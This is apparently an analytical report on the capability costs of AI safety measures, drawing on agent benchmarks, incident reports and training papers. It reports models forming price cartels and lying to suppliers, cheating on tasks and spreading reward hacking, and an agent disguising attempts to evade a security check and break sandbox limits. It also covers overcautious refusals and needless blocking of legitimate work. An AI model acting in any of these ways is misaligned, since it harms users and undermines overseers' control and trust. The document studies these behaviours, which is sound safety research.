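Results from Fable 5, tested two weeks later, weaken the guess that better conduct caused the drop in Opus 4.8's earnings. Fable 5 lied and colluded more than Opus 4.8, which should have recovered some of the money if the guess were right, but it still earned well below Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting. Opus 5.5 fits the critics' view a little better, since it stopped forming cartels and earned $1,947 less than Opus 5. But cartels could not have helped Opus 5 in single-agent runs, and the gap is smaller than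 Opus 5's own margin.

### Cartels and competition

In Arena, misconduct toward rivals can be profitable. Radio Royal describes how Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. When a rival machine ran out of Kit Kats, Opus 4.6 raised its own Kit Kat price by 75%.

Fable 5 was the only model to start a price-fixing agreement in five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, but GPT-5.5 never did. Because five games is a small sample, Andon Labs ran 24 more business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten, so the evidence that Fable 5 colludes more is moderate. Fable 5 also had more opportunities to collude because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. After adjusting for this, its rate of emails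 about coordinating prices was still more than double that of Opus 4.8.

In Arena, Fable 5 offered to collude with the other two models but finished behind both the one that accepted and the one that refused.

A game in July involved Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Breaking the agreement may have helped GPT-5.6 Sol, but a $400 lead is too small to show that it did. TechFeed also notes that Anthropic had just described Opus 5 as having the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. A model can do well on its developer's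 deception tests and still join cartels when a prompt rewards only profit.

### Models that suspect a test

Models often recognise that Vending-Bench is a simulation, which makes them less restrained in some cases and more restrained in others. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were part of the simulation. Opus 4.8 once declined to collude because doing so was "probably against the rules". Andon Labs concluded that Opus 4.8 refused more out of fear of consequences than out of ethics. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had more often given ethical reasons.

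A model's awareness that it is in a simulation weakens the comparison between restraint and results. If the model behaves well only because it expects the simulation to punish bad conduct, its earnings are weak evidence of how much having values reduces profit. A model that lies because nobody real can be hurt may treat actual customers better than the test suggests.

Suspicion can also make a model too cautious to trade well. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked 12th in November. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item based on a post by Andon, the model spent the year looking for traps. It recalled that the Vending-Bench paper assigned each product a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a set-up and doubted that the businesses it dealt with were real. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices,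 and it bargained weakly.

The agent's suspicion was partly justified, because the benchmark contains dishonest suppliers and planned bankruptcies. But an agent that orders little because it distrusts every supplier never learns which ones are reliable. This is a failure of exploration, and the agent's familiarity with the test explains it at least as well as safety tuning does.

A real business is harder for a model to dismiss as fake than a simulation, but nobody can rerun it under identical conditions. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* describes a compromise in which Andon copies the state of a real business into a simulation and continues from there. This could give a safety-tuned model and its control the same realistic starting point.

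### Real businesses

Some agents in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) acted with little restraint and still made no money, which suggests that restraint is not what holds agents back. Seven models each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it had never done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Total revenue across all seven models was zero. Most of the agents also chose to sleep for much of the time, one of them for more than 40 hours straight, so they lacked persistence as well as restraint.

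On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs began a more orderly version, *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Faisal (2026) describes the rules in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a website, email and the ability to create sub-agents. The agents could not contact strangers to sell to them, had to deliver within 24 hours and offer easy refunds, and were supposed to manage without human help. After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money.

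| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

Astra won because it spent the least. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, and Andon described its strategy as "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable". The ranking of the top two could easily be luck, since half of Fable's total loss came from one business that printed funeral programmes.

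Astra's calculation was correct, since an agent that left all $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all 15 businesses. But 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that Andon thinks Astra reached its conclusion more out of pessimism than from data. Every sale in the test came through Google Ads, so an agent that barely advertised had little way of finding out whether its ideas were any good.

How much that matters depends on how long the test lasts. Advertising buys information as well as customers, but 77 hours leaves little time to use that information. Fable's business selling energy-code reports to builders made four sales for $316 and lost $134, so it spent about $450. At $79 a report, two more sales from roughly the same spending would have made it profitable. Only 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business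 run by people, so there was room to improve. Over a year, Fable would have had a promising product to refine, while Astra would still have had to start looking for one.

Some of Astra's other behaviour looks more like over-caution. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, and it asked for human help 21 times in a test that provided none. It also read the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. Training a model to stay within its authority could well produce these habits. OpenAI had emphasised such restraint in GPT-6 Astra, this model's predecessor, but nobody has traced the refusals in MMM-Bench to a particular stage of training.

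In an ordinary company, asking a person before accepting a contract would be good judgment and would take a few minutes. MMM-Bench gave the agent nobody to ask, so its requests went unanswered. The refusals are therefore some of the best available examples of restraint blocking exploration, but the harm came from both the agent's caution and the set-up. The agent also turned away customers it could have served, which was a mistake regardless of the set-up.

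Refusing to be dishonest seems to have hurt results much less. Fable refused to enter a false birth date on a form, calling it "a false statement about identity", and still made 11 of the 12 sales. Neon twice entered made-up birth dates, promised customers things it did not yet have, and lost the most.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

An agent's business results depend on its skill and luck as well as its honesty. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. The tracker isolates one kind of misconduct by measuring how often an agent cheats on an ordinary task, for example by tampering with the program that scores it or crossing a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

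Gray Swan measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats and averages it over 25 scenarios. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with those in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
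| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Some of the strongest models cheat least, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the perfect score on the adapted ARC-AGI-3 games. The exact order near the top is uncertain because the range for Opus 5.5 (a 95% interval or similar) runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between Astra and Grok 4.7 is too large for such uncertainty to explain.

An agent that rarely cheats can also be dishonest in other ways. Opus 5.5 cheated in only 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, yet it invented prices to deceive suppliers in Vending-Bench. Grok 4.7 cheated about twelve times as often in Gray Swan's runs and earned $1,302 more than Opus 5.5 in Vending-Bench, where GPT-6 Sol earned more than both. Cheating rates also need to be read alongside success rates, because an agent that gives up at once never cheats. An agent with Astra's approach to MMM-Bench could score very well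 on a cheating test while getting little done.

Cheating is also hard to detect. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an automated monitor to find cheating in its own evaluations and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

An agent that rarely cheats when working alone may still cheat in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Most agents that rarely cheated alone did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% of those that saw a cheat accepted went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Long projects increasingly use many agents at once, so a restrained model may need protection from exposure to other agents' cheating as well as good training.

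## What deployed systems have shown

In 2026 some OpenAI staff had access to an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. It also took actions that nobody had approved, and OpenAI paused access to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, describes what went wrong and what the company changed before restoring limited access.

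### Persistence and restraint

Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed-off environment they worked in, but the new model often kept trying. In one case it was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better schedule for lowering the learning rate, and at least six later record entries cite its submission.

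OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the contest's instructions asked for a post on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions and made its submission public, after spending an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access. Earlier models had given up when they reached those restrictions.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem. When a security check blocked the first attempt, it disguised the next one and told the user it was doing so to get around the check.

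The earlier models' good behaviour at such barriers was therefore partly due to their lack of persistence. An agent that gives up at the first barrier will never break through one it should respect, but it will also abandon a job over a dead link. If it is made more persistent, it will stop in neither case unless it also learns to tell faults from limits. This conflict between persistence and restraint extends to exploration, because a model looking for a better training schedule should try another approach after a failure, but a model blocked by a security check should not.

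Coherence includes keeping to a task's constraints as well as its goal, so the speedrun agent was persistent but not coherent. For an hour it kept pursuing its goal of publishing its result, but it abandoned the limit on where to publish. A benchmark that scored only the result would have counted the run as a success.

OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. When it trained the new model to remember them, the model stayed aligned for longer. If an agent breaks a limit because it has lost track of an instruction from hundreds of steps earlier, this training makes it both safer and more coherent, so the two goals don't always conflict.

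The evidence for this is thin, though. OpenAI does not report how much longer the model stayed aligned or how it measured this, and it changed other parts of the model's alignment and safeguards at about the same time. Better memory also cannot explain everything, because in the case of the private solutions, the model described the check it was evading and so had not forgotten it.

OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. That judgment seems too lenient in one case, where the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop and failed only because the command timed out. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model did not always take the same actions in the replays, so some of the improvement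 may be due to chance.

OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and reports that improving the model's scores on them made it safer in use. A writer in the newsletter thezvi objected that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". The objection has force, since tests made from past incidents cover only the failures that somebody has noticed. OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, but it chose which incidents to publish and graded their severity itself. Its account shows that such failures happen, but outsiders can't use it to work out how often.

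### What the precautions cost OpenAI

One OpenAI employee, quoted by thezvi, called the model a "well loved system" and said that pausing access to it had slowed work inside the company.

Larger problems followed in July, when OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking skills got out of their sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and code. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's response. The table combines its figures with one from The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

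| Precaution at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Cost |
|---|---|
| Pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Hold on the largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still in force on August 18 |
| Wider monitoring of models that use tools | Roughly 20% of the computing needed to run the monitored models |
| Stricter security for Astra-class models | 59.2% fewer chips allocated to them within a week |

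The last figure overstates the loss, because OpenAI's allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2% in the same week. This increase would fully offset the loss if Astra-class models had been using about 23% of the chips. OpenAI lost time on its strongest models, but much of that computing went to other work.

It is also hard to calculate a total from the 20% figure, because OpenAI did not disclose how much of its computing it now monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers. By November the monitoring covered most uses inside and outside the company, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

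These precautions slow down the developer without making the model worse at reasoning, exploring or staying on task. The delay matters commercially if rivals don't slow down too. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards were strong enough that it didn't need to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that the disagreement could put the two companies on different release timelines. OpenAI's delay was short, and it released GPT-6 Astra in September.

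### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

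Beaumont (2026) also reports, in the Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. This is the same problem seen in July, although the model comes from the same line as GPT-6 Astra, which had never exceeded its authorised target in OpenAI's own test. Developers evidently cannot assume that a fix in one version will carry over to the next.

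OpenAI withheld the model because it had too little restraint, so customers did not get a more capable agent in October. Critics could count this as capability lost to safety, but safety tuning that taught the model to stay within its instructions would have let customers have its persistence as well.

The wait was also fairly short, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. That month, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. In Andon Labs' test with real businesses, GPT-6.2 Astra kept asking for human help when none was available. OpenAI may have overcorrected after GPT-6.1 Astra failed to check back, but the two models may differ in many other ways, and nobody outside the company can run GPT-6.1 Astra on the same businesses.

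### Requests that Claude Fable 5 passed to a weaker model

Anthropic took a different precaution with Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, by using separate classifiers to screen every request. In *Classifier Fallback & Billing*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) list three areas blocked at launch: offensive hacking techniques, biology and life sciences, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. They call the safeguards "deliberately conservative". Fortune (2026) reported that most blocked requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less powerful model.

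Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable sessions ran without a switch to Opus 4.8, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 broadly, rerouting risky requests to Opus 4.8*. But in Rentier Digital's *I Paid Premium Price for the Best AI Model on the Market*, a developer who logged 42 requests over four days reports that 69% of them (about 29) went to Opus 4.8. His work included a security audit and repairs to a login system and a server function that kept crashing.

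Both figures can be right. Anthropic counted sessions across all users, while the developer counted single requests in the kind of work most likely to trigger the filter. The filter can affect a small share of sessions overall and still deprive a minority of users of most of the benefit of a model that was due to cost twice as much as Opus 4.8 after a free period.

Anthropic concedes much of this in its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which also covers the later Fable 5.1 and 5.2. The company tells users to expect frequent switching even on routine cybersecurity tasks, and it does not recommend the Fable models for professional biology research or drug development. It also charges some users for biology requests that the filter blocks before the model has written anything, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It says false alarms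 are rarest in the categories where it charges for blocked requests, but gives no rates.

This design disrupts long tasks more than short ones. After a switch, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user changes it back, which may trigger the filter again because the original request is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an agent can trigger them with text its user never wrote.

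A low switch rate can add up over a long session. Suppose a 20-request session avoids a switch 95% of the time, and every request has the same independent chance of causing one. A 500-request session would then avoid a switch only $0.95^{25}$, or 28%, of the time. This estimate is rough because real alarms cluster by subject, so a long job on tax returns would avoid a switch far more often than one on network security.

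Routing also made the model hard to study. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because some of their test prompts were refused or went to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. A low score could therefore come from the filter or from Opus 4.8, and a tester who did not check which model had answered would mistake it for a loss of ability in Fable 5. Other organisations held back private test questions because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days.

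### The Rails repair task

The clearest example of lost work comes from the project behind Ruby on Rails, a widely used framework for building websites. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested each model on 21 programming tasks, with three attempts at each. One task was worded like a penetration-test report, a security tester's list of weaknesses for a developer to fix. Fable 5 failed all three attempts, while Fable 5.1, released on September 1, fixed every weakness in the same report.

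| Model | Successful runs | Cost of all 63 runs | Median time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 of 63 | $146 | 6.8 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58 of 63 | $75 | 5.4 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 of 63 | $120 | 9.7 minutes |

Fable 5 failed six runs, including all three attempts at the security task. Exactly three of its runs produced no code. If those were the security attempts, which seems likely, a refusal or a block explains the failures better than a bad repair does. Kryukov and Petrov do not separate the model's own refusals from the filter's, but they describe the newer model as less likely to mistake a security task for a security problem.

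The loss was specific to one kind of request, and it went away within three months while the overall score stayed about the same. Three attempts per task is a small sample, and Anthropic changed much else between the versions, as the halved cost suggests. Still, the recovery means that the loss was not necessary for safety. The loss also added little safety, since declining to repair a security hole leaves it open to attackers.

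### Filters and trained refusals

A developer who wants a model to turn down dangerous requests can train it to refuse or put a filter around it. The filter has an advantage for accuracy and exploration because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it cannot cause gradient interference or narrow the model's answers to the requests it lets through. A company can also adjust a filter without retraining the model, as Anthropic did with its biology classifier in August, and make exceptions for people it has vetted. Anthropic runs a verification programme through which security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions on its Opus models.

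Filters can still block a lot of harmless work. In the OR-Bench test described earlier, Claude Opus 5's filter caused nearly three quarters of the needless refusals, while the model refused about 7.5% of the harmless prompts that reached it. But the filter acted first and probably removed many prompts that the model would have refused anyway, so these results do not prove that filters are cruder than trained refusals. Repeating the test with each one turned off in turn would show whether they are.

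A filter also works only while the developer controls access to the model. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the filter, so its developer has to rely more on training. Companies that keep their models on their own servers can use both filters and training. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training), monitored its full runs, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it.

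### Pausing a task

OpenAI built a monitor for its long-running model that can pause an agent's task, whereas a refusal usually ends it. The monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can lead to an unacceptable outcome. If it finds signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false.

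Whether an agent refuses or pauses matters a great deal over hundreds of steps. Needlessly refusing as often as it makes mistakes halves the length of task it has a 50% chance of finishing. Needless pauses at the same rate don't change that length if the user always resumes the work. They only add waiting time, which may be ten minutes during the day or eight hours at night.

OpenAI made the first version of the monitor deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less. The company has not published how often the monitor pauses work by mistake, so outsiders cannot tell how much delay this causes. According to The Next Web's account of OpenAI's figures, staff already had to intervene at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A few more pauses would disrupt such tasks little, but they would remove much of the benefit of an agent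 meant to run alone for days.

The rule for training and evaluation runs is stricter. If the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is reasonable when a model might be breaking into other systems, but it also means a harmless run will stop if its actions are hard to interpret.

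For customers who build on OpenAI's models, the result is closer to a refusal. When the monitor blocks a request, the customer's program receives an error. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* instructs developers to stop all further actions in that conversation and not to retry the blocked work automatically. Staff can investigate and start again if they are on hand, but an unattended agent stops.

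Anthropic lets users turn off automatic switching to a weaker model. A blocked request then pauses the conversation until they reword it or send it to the weaker model themselves. Automatic switching may suit someone writing a quick script, but someone halfway through a long project may prefer to wait rather than let a weaker model take over the plan.

Monitoring has a weakness that neither setting fixes. OpenAI's system relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought, but OpenAI found in earlier research, cited by The Next Web, that this does not eliminate all misbehaviour and can lead a model to hide its intent. The long-running model was easy to catch in one respect, because it wrote that it was evading the check.

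### Fixed rules and explained principles

Developers also have to decide what form a model's limits should take. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its general-access Claude models. The constitution replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which here means not undermining appropriate human oversight.

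A fixed rule is easy to test and harder for an agent to argue its way around, but it produces needless refusals whenever its wording covers a harmless case. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, lost paying customers when it applied a 24-hour delivery rule too literally. A model given the reason for a rule can treat a list of security holes as harmless when it is sent to the person repairing them. But an agent that weighs reasons may also decide that its user's goal justifies getting past a security check, so a firm rule is safer where one wrong exception could do great harm.

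No developer has published how much work either approach interrupts or refuses. The nearest controlled figures come from the small reasoning models discussed earlier. The examples in STAR-1 reason through a written policy, while those in RealSafe-R1 follow a plain instruction to refuse clear risks. Training on STAR-1 led to about half as many needless refusals on XSTest as training on RealSafe-R1. Reasoning about a policy may therefore reduce needless refusals while making the model only slightly less safe, but RealSafe-R1 had fifteen times as many examples, which could also explain why it refused more.

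No such comparison exists for Claude, because models from before and after the new constitution differ in far more than their principles. Explaining the principles has not made the later models reliably honest. In Vending-Bench, Fable 5 formed cartels and lied to a supplier. Anthropic could learn more by training two copies of one model, one on rules alone and the other on the same rules with their reasons, and counting how often each refuses harmless work or breaks a limit.

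## Changes to training that reduce the loss

In the safety-tax experiment, training on refusal examples cut one reasoning model's accuracy by about half. Several groups have since tried to achieve the same safety with a smaller loss of ability by rewriting the examples, altering each training step or changing what earns a reward. Other researchers, working mostly on mathematics and creative writing, have tried to keep a model's answers varied during post-training. These remedies also help test what causes the losses, because if removing a suspected cause restores the lost ability, it was probably a real cause.

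### Safety data in the model's own words

The replies in a safety dataset usually come from another model. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* tests whether this is what hurts reasoning. In its method, distribution-grounded refinement (DGR), the model being trained first rewrites the safety data in its own words, handling each thought and each final answer separately. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it, a filter restores the original text. The model is then trained on this data with ordinary SFT.

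The main test used s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the model that had the largest safety tax, with the same high learning rate and five epochs of training. The table gives average accuracy on four reasoning and knowledge tests, and the average share of safe responses to three sets of harmful prompts.

| Safety data | Accuracy: original / rewritten | Safe responses: original / rewritten |
|---|---|---|
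| None (starting model) | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% / 48.7% | 99.5% / 96.3% |
| R1-Act | 21.1% / 42.3% | 98.4% / 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% / 44.1% | 98.4% / 98.1% |

Rewriting recovered about three quarters of the accuracy lost by training on DirectRefusal, but only a fifth of the accuracy lost by training on STAR-1. DirectRefusal's thoughts are a single fixed line and R1-Act's follow a fixed three-step form, whereas STAR-1's already contain long reasoning. A reasoning model that restates a one-line thought will probably write more than one line, so rewriting may have helped mainly by training the model to keep thinking, rather than by correcting a general mismatch of style. Comparing the length of the thoughts before and after rewriting would test this.

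Accuracy also fell as the number of original DirectRefusal examples grew, from 56.6% with 100 examples to 16.4% with 600. With the total fixed at 600, increasing the rewritten share from none to all raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. The 16.4% and the 29.0% seem to describe the same condition, 600 examples with nothing rewritten, so a single result could easily be a dozen points off, but both trends are much larger than that.

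The absolute scores are harder to trust. Under the same test settings, the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 19.2% on MATH-500, although Cho's team measured 64.6% for the base model it was built from. The tests limited the reasoning and answer to 5,000 tokens combined. Some of the apparent loss of reasoning may come from answers that were cut off at this limit or correct answers that the scoring missed.

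On s1.1-32B, average accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original DirectRefusal data and to 60.1% with the rewritten data. Rewriting the data cut the loss from about 21 points to about 8, but it also made the model easier to trick. On WildJailbreak, whose prompts disguise harmful requests, the model gave safe responses 82.0% of the time with the rewritten data, compared with 91.6% with the original.

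In a side experiment, training on ten STAR-1 examples, all harmful requests, raised the share of safe responses from 38.3% to 98.2%. It also caused over-refusal, cutting the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model answered from 100% to 30.2%. A model can learn to refuse from almost no data, so most of the training effort goes into teaching it which requests to refuse.

### Refusals that the model writes itself

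In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on its own responses. They put an instruction before each harmful prompt: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The model then wrote its own reasoning and refusal. It answered harmless prompts as usual. After a moderation model removed unsafe replies, they trained the original model on the rest, leaving out the added instruction.

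A short piece of algebra supports the idea. Let $p$ be the model's distribution of replies to a prompt, $\alpha$ the chance that a reply passes the safety filter, and $p^+$ the distribution of the replies that pass. For any distribution $r$ that contains only passing replies,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p) = -\log\alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p^+)$$

The first term is the same for every $r$, so the target closest to the old model is its own replies with the unsafe ones removed. If one reply in five is safe, that target's divergence from the old model is $-\ln 0.2$, or about 1.6. Safe replies from another model have a larger divergence unless their distribution matches that of the old model's safe replies.

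This result holds only approximately, because a model instructed to refuse may write different refusals than it would unprompted. Lee and colleagues derive a limit on the instruction's effect. They also correctly note that training on a close target does not guarantee good reasoning afterwards.

Leaving the instruction out did not work. In one comparison, five replies to each prompt were sampled without it, and the prompt was kept only if all five were safe. A prompt that gets a safe reply one time in five passes that test once in 3,125 tries, so the remaining data mostly covers requests the model already handled well. On Qwen3-8B, the average of the harmful-reply and over-refusal rates rose from 19.6% to 21.3% with this data, but fell to 4.5% with the instruction.

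ThinkSafe did well in most of the main tests. On Qwen3-4B, harmful replies to the HarmBench prompts fell from 38.2% to 9.6%, and average reasoning accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. Reasoning accuracy also rose on Qwen3-8B, from 76.1% to 78.4%, but that gain is not evidence for self-written data. Every method tested on that model, including DirectRefusal, raised GPQA by at least seven points, so the starting score was probably too low.

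The best evidence that it matters which model writes the safety data comes from an experiment by Lee's team. They had two models of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model, generate safety data with the refusal instruction, then trained each model on the other's data. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy. That would leave it at about 42%, well below the DeepSeek model's 54%, so imitating a weaker reasoner cannot fully explain the loss.

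But training on unfamiliar text does not always harm reasoning. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, with 1 meaning perfect prediction. For Qwen3-1.7B, ThinkSafe's data had a perplexity of 1.55 and STAR-1's had 7.35. The model averaged 64.9% on reasoning before any safety training, 64.4% after ThinkSafe, and 65.0% after STAR-1.

DirectRefusal, the dataset with the worst record, barely harmed reasoning in these runs too. Qwen3-1.7B lost 0.9 points and Qwen3-4B lost 0.2, while s1.1-7B lost 39 in the DGR experiment. Lee's team trained every model with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on. The starting models also differ, but the gentler update probably explains much of the difference. LoRA did not prevent over-refusal. After DirectRefusal, Qwen3-1.7B refused 61.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 2.0% after ThinkSafe.

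The DGR paper also reports a LoRA result that supports this. After training on rewritten DirectRefusal data with a compressed form of LoRA, s1.1-7B gave safe responses 98.7% of the time and scored 59.2% on reasoning, slightly higher than before the training. The matching run on the original data can't serve as a control, because all three safety scores stayed exactly the same and the model evidently learned nothing.

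However, LoRA does not always help. Sun's team used it in the gradient experiments described next, with a learning rate 100 times that of full training, and it did more damage than ordinary training in several settings.

### Removing conflict from the training step

In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun and colleagues left the safety data alone and changed what each training step does with it. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection, first computes gradients on small samples of general data. From each safety gradient $g$ it then subtracts whatever lies along those directions. If $u_1, u_2, \ldots$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the general gradients, the step uses

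$$\tilde g = g - \sum_j \langle g, u_j\rangle\, u_j$$

If the capability gradient is (1, 0), the method changes a safety gradient of (−3, 4) to (0, 4), which removes the component that would have made the capability worse. But it also changes (3, 4) to (0, 4), which removes a component that would have improved both safety and the capability.

The safety data was 10,000 prompts with refusals written by GPT-4o mini. The general data was 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of factual ones. Because the directions shift as the model changes, the program recomputed them every 30 steps during SFT and every 5 steps during DPO.

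The headline result is an "average gain" that rose from 33.98% with ordinary SFT and DPO to 42.74% with projection, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. To get this number, take each of ten benchmarks, work out the percentage change from the starting model's score, and average the ten. Four of the benchmarks show what that does:

| Benchmark | Starting model | Ordinary SFT and DPO | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
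| WildChat (toxic prompts refused) | 16.0% | 65.8% | 63.6% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.33% | 0.53% | 3.03% |
| IFEval (instructions obeyed) | 64.3% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| MMLU | 73.5% | 72.1% | 70.6% |

WildChat refusals roughly quadrupled, which counts as a gain of 311%. Averaged over ten benchmarks, that accounts for 31 of the 34 points gained by ordinary training. Projection adds another 8.76 points, mostly from SimpleQA, where a rise of 2.5 percentage points in accuracy counts as 7.5 points of gain because the starting score was so low. Sun and colleagues warn against reading the average without the separate scores.

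The IFEval result is much better evidence for the view that some of the alignment tax comes from gradient interference. Ordinary safety training lowered the model's instruction-following score by 12 points, and projection restored nearly all of them with little loss of safety.

It is harder to tell whether the directions correspond to particular abilities. During SFT, a reference set of helpful answers alone left the SimpleQA score at 1.16%, while factual answers kept it at 3.70%, as expected. But 200 school mathematics problems kept it at 3.44%, so something about their gradients other than the subject matter protected factual recall.

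All four safety tests count refusals or safe answers to prompts that a model should decline, and the XSTest evaluation uses only the unsafe half of that benchmark. A model that refused everything would get full marks, so the results don't measure over-refusal. Projection added a modest amount of computing time. An SFT run took 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, 1 hour 49 minutes without it, and 4 hours 5 minutes with 10,000 general examples mixed in instead.

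### Safety rewards and a one-sided projection

SAVeR² (November 2026), from a different team, removes overlap only when it does harm. With $g_s$ for the safety gradient and $g_r$ for the reasoning gradient, Sun and colleagues use

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

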